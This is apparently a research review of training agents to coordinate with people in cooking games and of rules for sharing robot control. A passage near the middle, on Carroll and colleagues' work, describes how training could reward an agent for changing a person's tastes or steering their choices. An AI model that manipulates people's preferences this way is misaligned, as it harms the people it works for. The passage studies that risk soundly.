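The agent acts on this information. In one Coordination Ring situation, it holds an onion, the nearer pot contains one onion and the other contains two. With a well-trained partner, it tends to use the nearer pot, since the partner will probably bring the last onion. With a poorly trained partner, it more often goes to the other pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

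### A test with 73 people

Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people online, aged 19 to 72. After a practice round, each played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, which the researchers assigned at random. Everyone played six games of 200 time steps, one for each training method, in random order. The methods were FCP, MEP, CEC, CECP, CoMeDi and PACE. CoMeDi, from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, builds a population with distinct conventions, and PACE rewards an agent for identifying its partner. For each game the program drew one of eight agents trained with the method, so the result did not depend on a single training run.

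The FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE agents had trained in the test kitchen, while the CEC and CECP agents had not. Even so, pairs with a CECP agent earned a significantly higher average return across the two kitchens than pairs with an agent from any other method.

After each game, people rated seven aspects of the agent's play on a five-point scale. They rated CECP agents as more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in the way than the other agents.

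Each person played with each kind of agent only once, in a game half as long as those in the original experiments, so these results concern first encounters. CECP beat CEC, but the study did not compare it with E3T, which had scored higher than CEC with people in the same two kitchens.

### Blocking a state

CEC and CECP require someone to generate new environments, which is easy in a grid game but much harder for a real kitchen or factory. Training also takes a lot of computing. A CEC run took Kang and colleagues about 44 hours, although it covered all the layouts at once.

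Their own method, state blocking, leaves the kitchen as it is and changes the partner's reward. The program picks a state, for example one in which a cook stands on a certain cell, and penalises partners for reaching it:

r̃ = r − α if the next state is blocked, and r̃ = r otherwise

The partner still has to make soup, so if the penalty falls on the usual route to the pot, it may go around the other side or pass onions across the counter. In practice, the penalty grows as the partner gets closer to the blocked state, which gives training a smoother signal.

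Two policies learn at the same time. The first receives the blocked state as an input and learns to work around it with a copy of itself. The second, which people will eventually play with, trains in the unchanged game, half the time with a copy of itself and half the time with a partner that is avoiding some state. It isn't told which state, so it has to respond to the partner's behaviour alone.

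Some states are essential. A partner that may not pick up a dish can no longer serve soup. The program therefore estimates how much each blocked state would lower the expected score, ΔV, and selects states with a probability proportional to

exp(−β · ΔV)

At the start of training β is 0, so every state is equally likely. β rises to 1 by the end, when a state that lowers the score by 2 is about one seventh as likely as a state that doesn't lower it.

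In the game with four agents and four goals, agents trained with state blocking scored 957. The next best method, FCP, scored 236, and separately trained self-play agents scored 77. In Overcooked-AI, state blocking had the highest cross-play score in every kitchen except Asymmetric Advantages.

In Kang and colleagues' games with people, state blocking did best in every kitchen. It averaged 2.9 deliveries per game, and E3T came second with 2.6. The 40 participants also rated state blocking highest for coordination with the agent, on a seven-point scale, and had the fewest collisions per delivery with it. The collision measure partly depends on the score, because a pair that delivers more soups gets a lower figure even if it collides just as often.

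Kang and colleagues tuned the penalty and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen, while the settings for the other methods were mostly fixed, which may account for part of state blocking's lead. Neither their study nor the one by Zhang and colleagues includes the other's method, so it is unclear whether CECP or state blocking works better with people.

### Is more variety always better?

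All these methods assume that training with varied partners prepares an agent for strangers. But FCP gained little from using partners from more than 32 self-play runs, and nothing from varying the partners' networks. The total amount of variety in a population of partners is therefore a poor guide to how useful the population will be.

Zhang and colleagues measured the disagreement between partners by comparing the actions they would choose in the same states. CoMeDi's partners disagreed most, with an average of 0.429 across the kitchens, followed by MEP's at 0.336 and FCP's at 0.309. CECP's partners disagreed least, at 0.299, yet the agent trained with them did best with people. The most varied population therefore need not produce the best agent, although disagreement may still help, because CECP also varied the kitchens.

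An average can also hide near-duplicates. In Forced Coordination, two of MEP's partners were almost identical, with a disagreement of 0.005. An agent learns little more from training with both than with one.

Adding partners that act at random can make agents worse at working with strangers. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* tried combining changing kitchens with E3T, using partners that acted at random half the time. The average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens was 28, compared with 131 for CEC alone. The researchers thought that the noisy partners made learning harder and that a larger network and longer training might help. CECP later combined varied partners and varied kitchens successfully, but it used trained partners and added the prediction task, so it is unclear which change explains the improvement.

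A related objection is that training with weak partners teaches an agent to work alone. Suppose passing onions across a counter leads to ten soups if the partner takes them and none otherwise, while working alone always leads to six. An agent that cannot tell its partners apart should work alone if more than 40 per cent of them fail to take the onions. In FCP, a third of the partners are untrained, and some of the half-trained ones may not take the onions either. An agent with memory can avoid this by watching its partner first, if training gives it enough reason to.

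Strouse and colleagues' results count against a strong version of this objection. Their agent did much better with both skilled partners and people when its training included the early copies. But they removed the untrained and half-trained copies together, so the benefit may have come mostly from the half-trained ones. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* borrows the idea of saved copies to collect data on how agents behave, but leaves out untrained partners on the assumption that people have at least basic skill. It uses copies that had reached 35, 70 and 100 per cent of the best reward.

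Kang and colleagues' experiments suggest that an agent learns most from partners that play imperfectly but can still finish the task in a different way. Without any blocked partners, the average cross-play score was only 126, compared with 279 when the program used ΔV to choose which states to block. When it chose states without regard to ΔV, more partners were unable to do essential parts of the task, and the average fell to 239. Blocking a single state usually worked better than blocking several.

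Their games with people also give some support to the worry about working alone. Pairs with E3T agents, trained with partly random partners, delivered almost as many soups as pairs with state-blocking agents. But members of the E3T pairs received an item from each other only 0.7 times per game, compared with 2.2 times with state blocking. Random partners cannot be the whole explanation, because the figure for plain self-play agents was just as low, at 0.6. An agent may fail to learn to take an onion from someone because its training partners were too unreliable to offer one or, in self-play, because its copy had settled on a way of cooking that never required it.

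## What happens when people and agents adapt to each other?

FCP and CECP freeze the training partners before the final agent learns to play with them, but a human partner keeps learning. After a few games, a person may notice that the agent never uses the top pot and start filling it themselves. If the agent has meanwhile inferred that this person prefers the bottom pot, its estimate is already out of date.

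### Why a person is a moving target

The policy πₕ(b | s) that stands in for a person depends only on the current state. For someone who learns, the chance of each action also depends on what has happened so far:

πₕ(b | s, h)

Here h is the history of play, including the agent's own actions, so what the agent does now can change how the person acts several games later. In Cramped Room, for example, some people learned to keep out of the self-play agent's way.

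Two partners who both adapt can also get in each other's way. If a person and an agent collide while moving in opposite directions around Coordination Ring, they will keep colliding if both reverse direction after every collision, but will collide only once if just one of them reverses. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner. As a remedy, Loftin and Oliehoek proposed ordering the adaptation so that one side reasons about how the other adapts.

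Designers have three main ways to prepare an agent for a partner who changes:

- They can train a robust policy that does well on average with many partners. It may never work out what kind of partner it has. Biswas and colleagues warn that such an agent can settle for a routine that works tolerably with everyone, or ignore its partner altogether.
- They can train an agent to identify the partner's strategy during play and choose a response that suits it. An early example, *Adaptive Agent Architecture for Real-time Human-Agent Teaming* (2021), used a library of pre-trained agents in a game in which one spaceship acts as bait for a fortress and the other shoots at it.
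- They can train the agent with partners that themselves adapt, so that it can learn how its own behaviour changes theirs.

The agent's neural network can stay the same during play in all three cases. Training determines how the agent uses the information it gathers about its partner.

### Identifying a strategy during play

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduced TALENTS, an agent that learns what strategies exist from recorded games, so no designer has to list them. Training takes four steps:

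1. Simulated agents from a partner population play with one another in every pairing, and the program records the games.
2. As in GAMMA, a variational autoencoder learns to compress a stretch of play into a short list of numbers. From this list and the current situation, it predicts the player's next few actions.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts these lists into groups, each of which stands for one strategy. It chooses the number of groups from the data.
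4. The final agent trains with partners generated from the groups. It knows which group each partner comes from, and this makes some of its own actions more likely and others less so.

Nobody tells the agent which group a new partner belongs to. At every time step, the program therefore asks what each strategy would have the partner do next, and compares the predictions with the partner's actual move. Each of the K strategies has a weight w, which changes in two stages:

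w̃ ∝ w · exp(−η · ℓ), with ℓ = −log p(partner's action | strategy)

new w = (1 − α) · w̃ + α/K

The first stage gives more weight to strategies that assigned a high probability to what the partner did, and η sets how strongly. The second stage takes a fraction α of the total weight and shares it equally among the strategies. The agent then plays its response to the strategy with the highest weight.

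The second stage matters when a person changes their mind. Suppose there are only two strategies, filling pots and serving. An action typical of one strategy has probability 0.8 under it and 0.2 under the other, and η is 1. After ten pot-filling actions, the first stage alone gives odds of more than a million to one that the person is a pot filler. If they then switch to serving, it takes ten serving actions to bring the odds back to even. With the second stage added and α = 0.1, the weight of serving never falls below 0.05, and two serving actions are enough to put it ahead.

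To test this, the researchers replaced the agent's partner halfway through a game. A version of TALENTS without the second stage failed to adjust and earned less in the second half.

The researchers compared TALENTS with GAMMA and with a plain best-response agent, which trained directly with the same population and had no information about strategies. They used a harder version of Overcooked-AI, with two recipes, three cooking stations, time limits on orders and bonuses for fast delivery. With 12 new simulated partners, TALENTS had the highest average score in three of the four kitchens, whichever of three populations it had learned from. In the fourth, Forced Coordination, the plain agent always won, for example by 79 points to 57. The researchers think that many of the generated partners there were too ineffective for TALENTS to earn enough reward to learn the task properly.

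The researchers then ran an online study in which 119 people each played three four-minute games, one with each type of agent, in one of three kitchens. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents. People also rated TALENTS higher than the plain agent on trust and on how fluently the team worked, but the researchers reported no significant advantage over GAMMA on either.

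These results come from fewer people than the headline figure, because the researchers removed inactive players and survey answers from people who failed attention checks. If the researchers used a standard analysis for this design, the reported statistics imply about 86 people in the comparison of scores and 64 in the ratings. The researchers had to slow the agents down because people take only three or four actions a second in a game that allows ten.

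### Remembering games and tracking intentions

TALENTS reduces a partner to one of several types. *CooT* instead gives the agent a record of its last five games with its current partner. The agent is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. The researchers first trained 36 simulated partners with hidden preferences and, for each one, a separate agent that responded to it as well as possible. The transformer then learned to predict the responding agent's next action from the current situation and several past games. During play, the past games in its input change its behaviour while its internal settings stay fixed, which is called in-context learning.

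In Coordination Ring, 36 people each played eight games in a row with each of four agents. Pairs with CooT averaged 63.5 points, compared with 53.0 for MEP, 51.0 for an agent that imitated the responding agents without the record of past games, and 40.5 for an agent trained by reinforcement learning with partners that had hidden preferences. Half the participants chose CooT as the best partner. Participants rated CooT only slightly more adaptive than MEP, at 3.1 compared with 2.9, so those who preferred it may also have had other reasons. With simulated partners, CooT improved over about 15 games, so eight games with a person may not have shown its full ability.

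When the researchers replaced one simulated partner with another that had different preferences, CooT took between one and six games to return to its usual score. It adds a game to its record only when the game is over, whereas TALENTS updates its estimate after every action. CooT performed worse when its record held more than five games. The researchers attribute this to old games no longer matching the partner's current behaviour.

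*Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that infers what its partner intends to do next. A person and the agent move through a maze with nine subtasks, and either can complete any of them. After each of the person's moves, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the person is heading for each remaining subtask. The agent's policy receives these probabilities as part of its state, so it can choose actions that make sense under several possible intentions.

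In simulations, the agent earned an average of 775.2 points when it inferred the person's intentions, 776.1 when it knew them and 773.4 when it had no information about them. Each step cost 2 points, so inferring the intentions gained the equivalent of about one step over having no information. An agent that always acted on its single best guess earned 763.1. In this maze, planning for several possible intentions raised the score more than knowing the actual one.

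Lin and colleagues tested only simulated people, who planned as if they were working alone, except that they skipped subtasks the agent had already finished. The study therefore cannot show what happens when a person starts to anticipate the agent.

### Training with partners that adapt

A TALENTS agent can detect that its partner has changed strategy, but the partners it trains with do not change strategy in response to what it does. NestRL was designed to teach an agent how its partner adapts to its actions. Biswas and colleagues used a version of Overcooked in which two cooks can make any of three salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each cook's side of the kitchen, so the cooks have to settle on the same recipe without talking. They play five games in a round, which gives them time to learn about each other.

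The formal model is an interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or I-POMDP. It replaces the state of the kitchen, s, with a pair (s, m), where m is a model of the partner: what they believe and how they act on it. The partner's beliefs may include a model of the agent, which may include a model of the partner, and so on without end. Biswas and colleagues stop at the second level:

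- A level-0 player responds only to the kitchen and does not model its partner. In this game it has a recipe and sticks to it.
- A level-1 player works out which recipe a level-0 partner is making and joins in.
- A level-2 player takes into account that its partner is trying to work out what it will do.

Computing all these beliefs exactly would take too long, so NestRL approximates them by training agents one level at a time. Designers write the level-0 policies by hand. NestRL trains several level-1 agents, each with a different set of level-0 partners, and freezes them. It then trains the final agent, at level 2, with randomly chosen level-1 partners. This agent's network keeps a summary of the history of play, from which it has to learn how its partner will react.

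Freezing each level before training the next also makes it harder for partners to develop a private code. Biswas and colleagues found that agents that learned together in pairs from scratch succeeded in every game with their own partner but in only 18.75 per cent of games with a partner from another run. For agents trained in the nested order, the success rate fell by only 5 to 28 percentage points with new partners.

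Biswas and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, nested training cannot produce private codes. One is that a single policy can do as well with each training partner as a policy made for that partner alone. This assumption is hard to meet because an agent needs time to find out which partner it has.

The level-1 agents learned to wait, committing to a recipe after their level-0 partner in 85.5 per cent of games. The level-2 agent learned to go first, which it did in 79.6 per cent of games with new level-1 partners. When it led, the partner took up its recipe 84 per cent of the time. Nobody had programmed these roles, but they solve the problem of two partners who keep changing direction at the same time.

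When each partner could make only some of the salads, the level-2 agent instead picked up one ingredient, held it and watched what the partner did. If the partner could not use that ingredient, the agent switched to a suitable recipe in 61 per cent of games. The pair delivered a salad in 21 per cent of the games in which the agent switched, and in none of those in which it did not.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the order of training. NestRL's own network succeeded in 63 per cent of games with new adaptive partners after ordinary training with level-0 agents, and in 82 per cent after nested training. PACE, the earlier method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner, improved from 56 to 83 per cent when Biswas and colleagues trained it in the nested order. Four other designs also improved. Each design faced level-1 partners of the same design, so these figures show how much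 each one gained, but not which is best.

### What 25 people did with NestRL

Biswas and colleagues then recruited 25 people, who each played two rounds of five games with each agent. Pairs delivered a salad in 79.6 per cent of games with NestRL and 52.0 per cent with PACE (p = 0.024). The delivery rate rose during a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE, and the difference in trend was significant (p = 0.008). People also felt less time pressure with NestRL and rated it as more adaptive. Its average rating for taking the initiative was also higher, but that difference was not significant.

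The researchers attribute the rising delivery rate to the agent adapting to the person. But the people were learning too, and the delivery rate does not measure how much each side contributed. The agent's design clearly mattered, because people had the same chance to get used to PACE and did not improve with it. An experiment could separate the two effects by resetting the agent's memory between games while keeping the same person.

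Other evidence also suggests that PACE is a weak baseline. It scored lowest overall of eight methods in *CooT*'s tests with simulated partners, below agents that only imitated recorded play. In the study with people, the PACE agent had trained in its original way, with partners that do not adapt. The study therefore supports nested training, but it does not show that NestRL works better with people than TALENTS, CooT or a PACE agent trained in the nested order.

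### Teaching people to work with an agent

People can also adapt to agents, and designers can help them by providing training. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026) treats this adaptation as a set of teamwork skills and investigates whether people can learn them efficiently.

The timing of the guidance may matter. In *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people did an unfamiliar logistics task with an AI partner. Some received early guidance on how to use the partner's help, while others learned at their own pace. The guided group worked with the AI much more robustly and tended to score higher.

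The gain in score is less certain than the gain in teamwork. *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams* (Wu, Lange and colleagues, 2024) compared the same kinds of practice in two earlier pilot studies with an open-ended design challenge. Guidance again led to much more robust teamwork but did not improve performance on the task. People can evidently learn to make more use of an agent without getting better results, perhaps because the agent can contribute little to some tasks.

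Participants in the cooking-game experiments in *CooT* had a warm-up game but no guided practice in working with an agent. Their scores therefore measure how well an agent does with people who have to discover its habits for themselves. An agent with a rigid but simple habit might do much better with people who already know about it, and might then need less ability to adapt.

### When the agent changes the person

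NestRL's agent gets its partner to make the recipe it has chosen. This influence is useful here because all three salads count the same and the pair only has to agree. Influence can also help someone who is playing badly. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Hong, Levine and Dragan showed how an agent could learn to give this help. Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent from existing recordings, without letting it experiment on people. Their recordings showed people playing together imperfectly, and none showed one player successfully influencing another. The agent still learned to steer people towards better play by combining pieces of the recorded behaviour. When it also modelled the person's strategy, it could change that strategy and not just the next action.

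Steering someone is easy to defend when both partners want the same thing and the score measures it. But a player who prefers one salad may help make another because the agent has already picked up the ingredients for it. Judged by delivery rate, that game would be a success. Biswas and colleagues suggest studying partners with private preferences in future work.

An agent may also change what a person prefers. In 2024, Micah Carroll, the first author of the study that introduced Overcooked-AI, and others examined this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual formal models assume that a person's wants are fixed. Carroll and his co-authors make them part of the state, as a quantity θ that can change over time and that the agent's actions can affect. The agent's objective is then no longer complete. It is supposed to maximise

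Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ)

but someone has to specify which θ to use: the person's wants at the start, at each moment, or at the end.

A small example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose an agent can make either one tomato soup or two onion soups in each of ten games. The person gets 3 units of enjoyment from a tomato soup and 1 from an onion soup, but after two games of only onion soup, their taste permanently reverses.

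| Wants that count | Ten games of tomato soup | Ten games of onion soup |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 20 |
| At each moment | 30 | 52 |
| At the end | 30 | 60 |

If only what the person originally wanted counts, the agent should make tomato soup. Under either of the other two objectives, it should make onion soup and change the person's taste. The agent would not need to intend to manipulate anyone, because training would favour the change for leading to a higher total.

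Counting only people's original wants does not solve the problem either. People often welcome a change in their tastes, for example when they come to enjoy a difficult game or a new kind of food. An agent bound to their original wants would have no reason to help with such a change, and might even work against one that was already happening. Carroll and his co-authors compared eight possible objectives and found that each one either left room for influence that people would not want or made the agent too cautious to be useful.

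They also considered how far ahead the agent plans. An agent that counts only the current game gains nothing from changing a person's tastes if the benefit comes in a later game. A short horizon therefore removes some of the incentive to change people, but not all, since an agent can still influence someone within a single game. But it also leaves the agent no reason to spend one game helping a person learn something that would make the next nine better.

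## How can control over actions be shared between a person and an agent?

In Overcooked-AI, each player moves their own cook, but a robot arm, a car or a drone has only one set of motors. If a person and an agent both send it commands, a designer has to decide which command it carries out at each moment. There are four main ways to arrange this.

| Arrangement | Who determines each action | Example |
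|---|---|---|
| Person alone | The person | Someone steers a robot arm with a joystick (teleoperation) |
| Agent with a supervisor | The agent, until the person steps in | A car drives itself while the driver watches |
| Handover | The person and the agent in turn | An agent takes over one of several tasks when its operator is busy |
| Shared autonomy | Both, through a rule that combines their commands | An agent corrects a person's joystick movements |

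An agent that only gives advice belongs in the first row because the person can refuse the advice. A person who sets an agent's behaviour before a round and then lets it play is closer to a supervisor.

Researchers use these names inconsistently. *SAFe-Copilot* (2025) uses "shared autonomy" both for human supervision of a car and for a mode in which software compares the driver's plan with the autonomous system's and carries out one of them. In this report's terms, the second is a handover, because only one side's plan determines what the car does.

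### Averaging two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that earlier kinds of robot assistance fit a common scheme, policy blending. The robot predicts what the person wants and then combines its own command with theirs. In the usual version, the result is a weighted average:

a = w · a_agent + (1 − w) · a_person

Here a is the command the robot carries out, and w is the agent's share of control, from 0 (the person alone) to 1 (the agent alone). Suppose the person commands a robot arm to move forward at 10 cm per second, while the agent commands it to move left at 10 cm per second. With w = 0.5, the arm moves diagonally, at 5 cm per second forward and 5 cm per second left.

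The division of control between a person and an agent can vary. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded from a user study that the division should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

But averaging two good commands can produce a bad one. If the person wants to pass a post on the left and the agent wants to pass it on the right, an equal blend steers the robot straight into the post. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (2016) mentions a simpler case, in which the person chooses "up", the agent chooses "down", and the two commands cancel out because they count equally. One remedy is to blend the probabilities of the actions instead of the actions themselves, so that the robot goes either up or down.

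Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, traced the problem to a hidden assumption that each side has one preferred course and finds others worse the further they are from it. Someone facing a post has two good courses, one on each side, with a bad one between them. Trautman also proved that averaging is generally not the best rule when agreement with the operator, safety and efficiency all count. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) still describes averaging as a common starting point for shared control.

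### Overruling only poor actions

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a rule that selects one action instead of averaging two. Their agent first learns the value (expected future reward) of every action, given the situation and the person's current input. The rule then looks at all actions worth at least

(1 − α) × the best value

and carries out the one closest to what the person asked for. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much leeway the person has. A higher α therefore gives the person more control, whereas a higher w in the blending formula gives them less.

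Suppose going left is worth 10, straight 8 and right 3, and the person asks to go straight. At α = 0.1, an action must be worth at least 9 to qualify, so the agent overrules the person and goes left. At α = 0.3, the threshold falls to 7, so the agent goes straight as asked.

Reddy and colleagues first subtract the lowest value from every value, which turns 10, 8 and 3 into 7, 5 and 0. The thresholds become 6.3 and 4.9, and the outcome does not change in either case. The subtraction matters when values are negative. If the best action is worth −2 and α is 0.5, the threshold without subtraction is −1, and not even the best action reaches it.

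This rule can also produce an action that neither side would choose. If the person asks to go right at α = 0.3 while the agent rates left highest, the machine goes straight because that is the closest permitted action. Unlike blending, the rule allows this compromise only if the agent rates it nearly as highly as its own choice. This protection depends on the accuracy of the agent's estimates, so an agent that misjudges the value of actions will wrongly overrule people.

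If α were set to 0, the agent would always take its best action. Reddy and colleagues avoided this where they could because people steer by watching the effects of their commands. If their commands keep having no effect, people lose that feedback and their commands get worse.

### A lunar lander and a drone

Reddy and colleagues tested the rule with 12 people in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The agent could not see the flags, so it had to work out the landing site from the person's key presses and the reward at the end of each game. Each person played 30 games alone and 30 with the agent, with α set to 0.6, or to 0 whenever the person pressed no keys.

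All 12 people landed more often and crashed less often with the agent's help. The pairs also landed more often than the agent alone, but they crashed more often than it did. The agent's lower crash rate did not make it useful alone, because it did not know where to land. With a simulated pilot that did nothing, it crashed in 15.6 per cent of games and reached the landing site in only 2.6 per cent. The partnership therefore showed synergy when judged by landings but not by crashes.

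The best α depended on the pilot. One simulated pilot chose good actions but was slow to change them, and did best when α was about 0.5. Another pushed left or right towards the site and ignored gravity. It did best when α was 0, because its commands were useless as actions but the agent could still use them to work out where to go.

An agent trained with the pilot that ignored gravity landed with that pilot in 46 per cent of games, while an agent trained with the slow pilot never did. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) still describes choosing the simulated person as a central difficulty in training assisting agents. Imitations of real people need a lot of data and, like Overcooked-AI's human proxies, are unreliable in situations missing from the recordings.

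In a second study, four people had to land a real drone on a pad with its camera facing an object that only they knew, such as a red chair. The drone succeeded more often when the person and the agent flew it together than when either flew it alone, although the pairs again crashed more than the agent alone. People first turned the camera towards the object and then let the agent fly to the pad. Reddy and colleagues call the evidence mainly anecdotal because so few people took part.

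Unlike the lander study, the drone study also tested an arrangement in which the person decided when control passed between them and the agent. While the person was pressing a key, α was 1, so every action qualified and the drone did exactly what they asked. When they let go, α was 0 and the agent flew.

### Which rule works best?

In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared handover with two forms of blending. Their agent was a pretrained vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They did not train it further by reinforcement learning, but the rules for combining commands would also work with an agent trained that way.

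Fourteen people used a gamepad to control a robot arm in simulation, and 13 of them also controlled a real one, watching it through a webcam. The tasks included stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup. People tried each task three times alone and three times under each of three rules, without knowing which rule was active:

- Under takeover, the person has full control while moving the stick, and the agent has full control otherwise.
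- Under equal blending, the robot averages the two commands while the person moves the stick.
- Under agreement-based blending, the agent's share depends on the angle θ between the two commands: w = 1/(1 + e^(−6 cos θ)).

The last formula gives the agent almost complete control, a share of 0.998, when its command points the same way as the person's, which is when it is already doing what the person wants. Each side gets half when the commands are at right angles, and the agent's share drops to 0.002 when they are opposite.

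| | Person alone | Agent alone | Takeover | Equal blending | Agreement-based blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation (%) | 44.0 | 8.3 | 65.5 | 44.0 | 75.0 |
| Success with the real arm (%) | 34.5 | 8.3 | 77.4 | 64.3 | 67.2 |
| Workload in simulation (0–100) | 49.0 | – | 32.2 | 53.1 | 31.1 |
| Workload with the real arm (0–100) | 53.8 | – | 36.2 | 38.5 | 41.2 |

With the real arm, all three rules produced significantly more successes than the person alone, but in simulation only agreement-based blending did. Equal blending brought no improvement there, probably because one task required people to push against the agent's movement for a long time, which cancelled out much of their effort. The problem with "up" and "down" therefore also affects real users.

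Most of the rules produced synergy, but the conditions favoured it. The agent could do parts of a task well but rarely finished one alone, and the person had to step in less than half of the time. A person would have less to add when working with a more reliable agent.

In *FlashBack* (2025), participants who used a real robot to insert a peg rated shared autonomy with an assisting agent as more helpful, collaborative and trustworthy than direct control, and most of them preferred it.

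### The feeling of being in control

People may succeed more often with an agent and still feel that the machine no longer does what they tell it. Psychologists call the experience of causing events through one's own actions the sense of agency. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) measured it in 24 people who used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards an object.

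The software blended each person's command with its own, which pointed straight at the object. It knew the goal and was not a learning agent. The blending affected only the direction of movement. The arm moved only while the person pushed the joystick, even when the software set the whole direction.

Participants made pairs of movements with different values of w, then rated how far they felt they had controlled the second one. Their sense of agency fell as the software's share rose. The arm also took shorter paths when the software had more control, so people tended to feel more in control when the arm took longer, less efficient paths (correlation 0.52). But some nearly direct movements were still rated above the middle of the scale.

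Those exceptions may arise because, as Collier and colleagues suggest, people notice the angle between the command they give and the movement they see. If a person pushes forward and the software steers left, the arm moves 18 degrees off the person's course at w = 0.25, 45 degrees at w = 0.5 and 72 degrees at w = 0.75. If both steer forward, the angle is zero whatever the share. If so, agreement-based blending should do little harm to the sense of agency, because it gives the agent most control where the angle is small. Zhou and colleagues did not measure this.

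Collier and colleagues then gave participants a dial to set w, after telling them that speed did not matter. In about 54 per cent of the 192 trials, the average setting was at or near 0.5. This is weak evidence of what people want, because the dial started at 0.5 and participants did not move it in two thirds of the trials. About 20 per cent of trials were near full automation, and 5 per cent used no automation.

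Other evidence on preferences is mixed. In an earlier three-week study described by Collier and colleagues, people with spinal cord injuries were on average more satisfied with manual control than with full automation, even though automation took significantly less effort. Yet none of Zhou and colleagues' participants ranked manual control first with the real arm, where it had failed about two times in three. People may give up control more willingly when they cannot do the task without help.

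Being in control also gives people practice. Because assistance may make people's own skills fade, *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) introduces a method that aims to improve how well they do once the help ends. In Lunar Lander, simulated learners who trained with this method later did better alone than those who trained with Reddy and colleagues' method or standard blending, and they crashed less while learning.

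### Helping without guessing the goal

An assisting agent usually has to infer what the person wants, and it may guess wrong. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed an agent that does not guess. It instead tries to keep as many outcomes as possible within the person's reach, which they measure as empowerment:

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

A is a sequence of the person's actions starting in state s, and S_T is the state T steps later. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions helps predict S_T. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions.

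If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Someone locked in a room can reach only that room, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If a robot opens doors to three more rooms, the person can reach four rooms, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A second door into the same room adds nothing, and neither does a door too small to walk through.

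The agent then trains on the reward

R = R_original + c · E_person

R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight given to empowerment. Nobody has to tell the agent which room the person wants to enter.

Du and colleagues first tested this on a grid where a simulated person was hemmed in by blocks that only the agent could move. When the person was trapped in the centre, an agent that inferred the goal from the person's movements always succeeded if it had two candidate goals and one was correct. It succeeded in 55 per cent of trials if neither was correct, and in 50 per cent if it treated every cell as a possible goal. This agent sometimes pushed a block onto the real goal, and the person then stood beside the block and gave no further clues. The empowerment agent always succeeded, but the person took an average of 4.8 steps, compared with 2.6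 with the goal-inferring agent when one of its two candidates was correct.

Empowerment takes too long to compute in a fast game, so Du and colleagues used a rough substitute for Lunar Lander. They simulated ten random continuations from the current state and measured how widely the final positions varied. Twenty people each played 50 games with an agent that received this measure as a bonus and 50 with one that did not. The players landed in 33 per cent of games with the bonus and 17 per cent without it (p < 0.0001).

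The agent had learned to slow and steady the craft. Participants said that parts of the game became easier, but some noticed that they had less control over the side thrusters. Their average rating for having enough control was higher with the bonus (4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.6), but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. An agent can evidently let a person achieve more outcomes while reducing their control over some individual movements.

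If the bonus's weight, c, is too high, the agent keeps hovering and overrides a person who is trying to land, because the craft can reach more places from the air than after landing. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that helping one person in this way can also reduce what a bystander is able to do.

### An agent that decides when to take over

When a job has several tasks, the agent can take over a whole task instead of correcting individual movements. In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to decide which task to take over and when. They used a NASA simulation in which one person keeps a crosshair on a moving target, resets gauges and warning lights, keeps fuel tanks within limits and responds to radio instructions.

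The software could perform any of the four tasks almost perfectly, but only one at a time, so the agent's policy only had to choose which task to automate, if any. Singh and colleagues trained the policy on recordings of nine people from an earlier study, using a reward that favored good performance, keeping the person active and leaving the automation off.

The agent observed the state of the tasks, along with physiological signals such as heart rate and breathing. The signals seem to have helped only a little. Before testing the agent with people, the researchers used the recordings to estimate how much reward different versions would receive. Adding physiological signals to the task information raised the estimated reward by 0.3 per cent, and raised the estimated gain over an agent that acts at random by about 23 per cent.

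Nineteen new participants then worked through two 52.5-minute sessions, in which the load changed every 7.5 minutes between light, normal and excessive. In one session, a rule-based agent stepped in when it estimated that the person was overloaded. In the other, participants had either the learned agent or a version of it that kept training during the session. They rated their experience from 1 to 5 after each 7.5-minute stretch.

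| Rating during the sessions | Rule-based agent | Learned agent | Agent that continued to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, all loads | 3.04 | 3.54 | 3.20 |
| Workload, all loads | 2.71 | 2.38 | 2.99 |
| Fluency, all loads | 3.09 | 3.40 | 3.06 |
| Fluency under overload | 2.81 | 3.07 | 2.67 |

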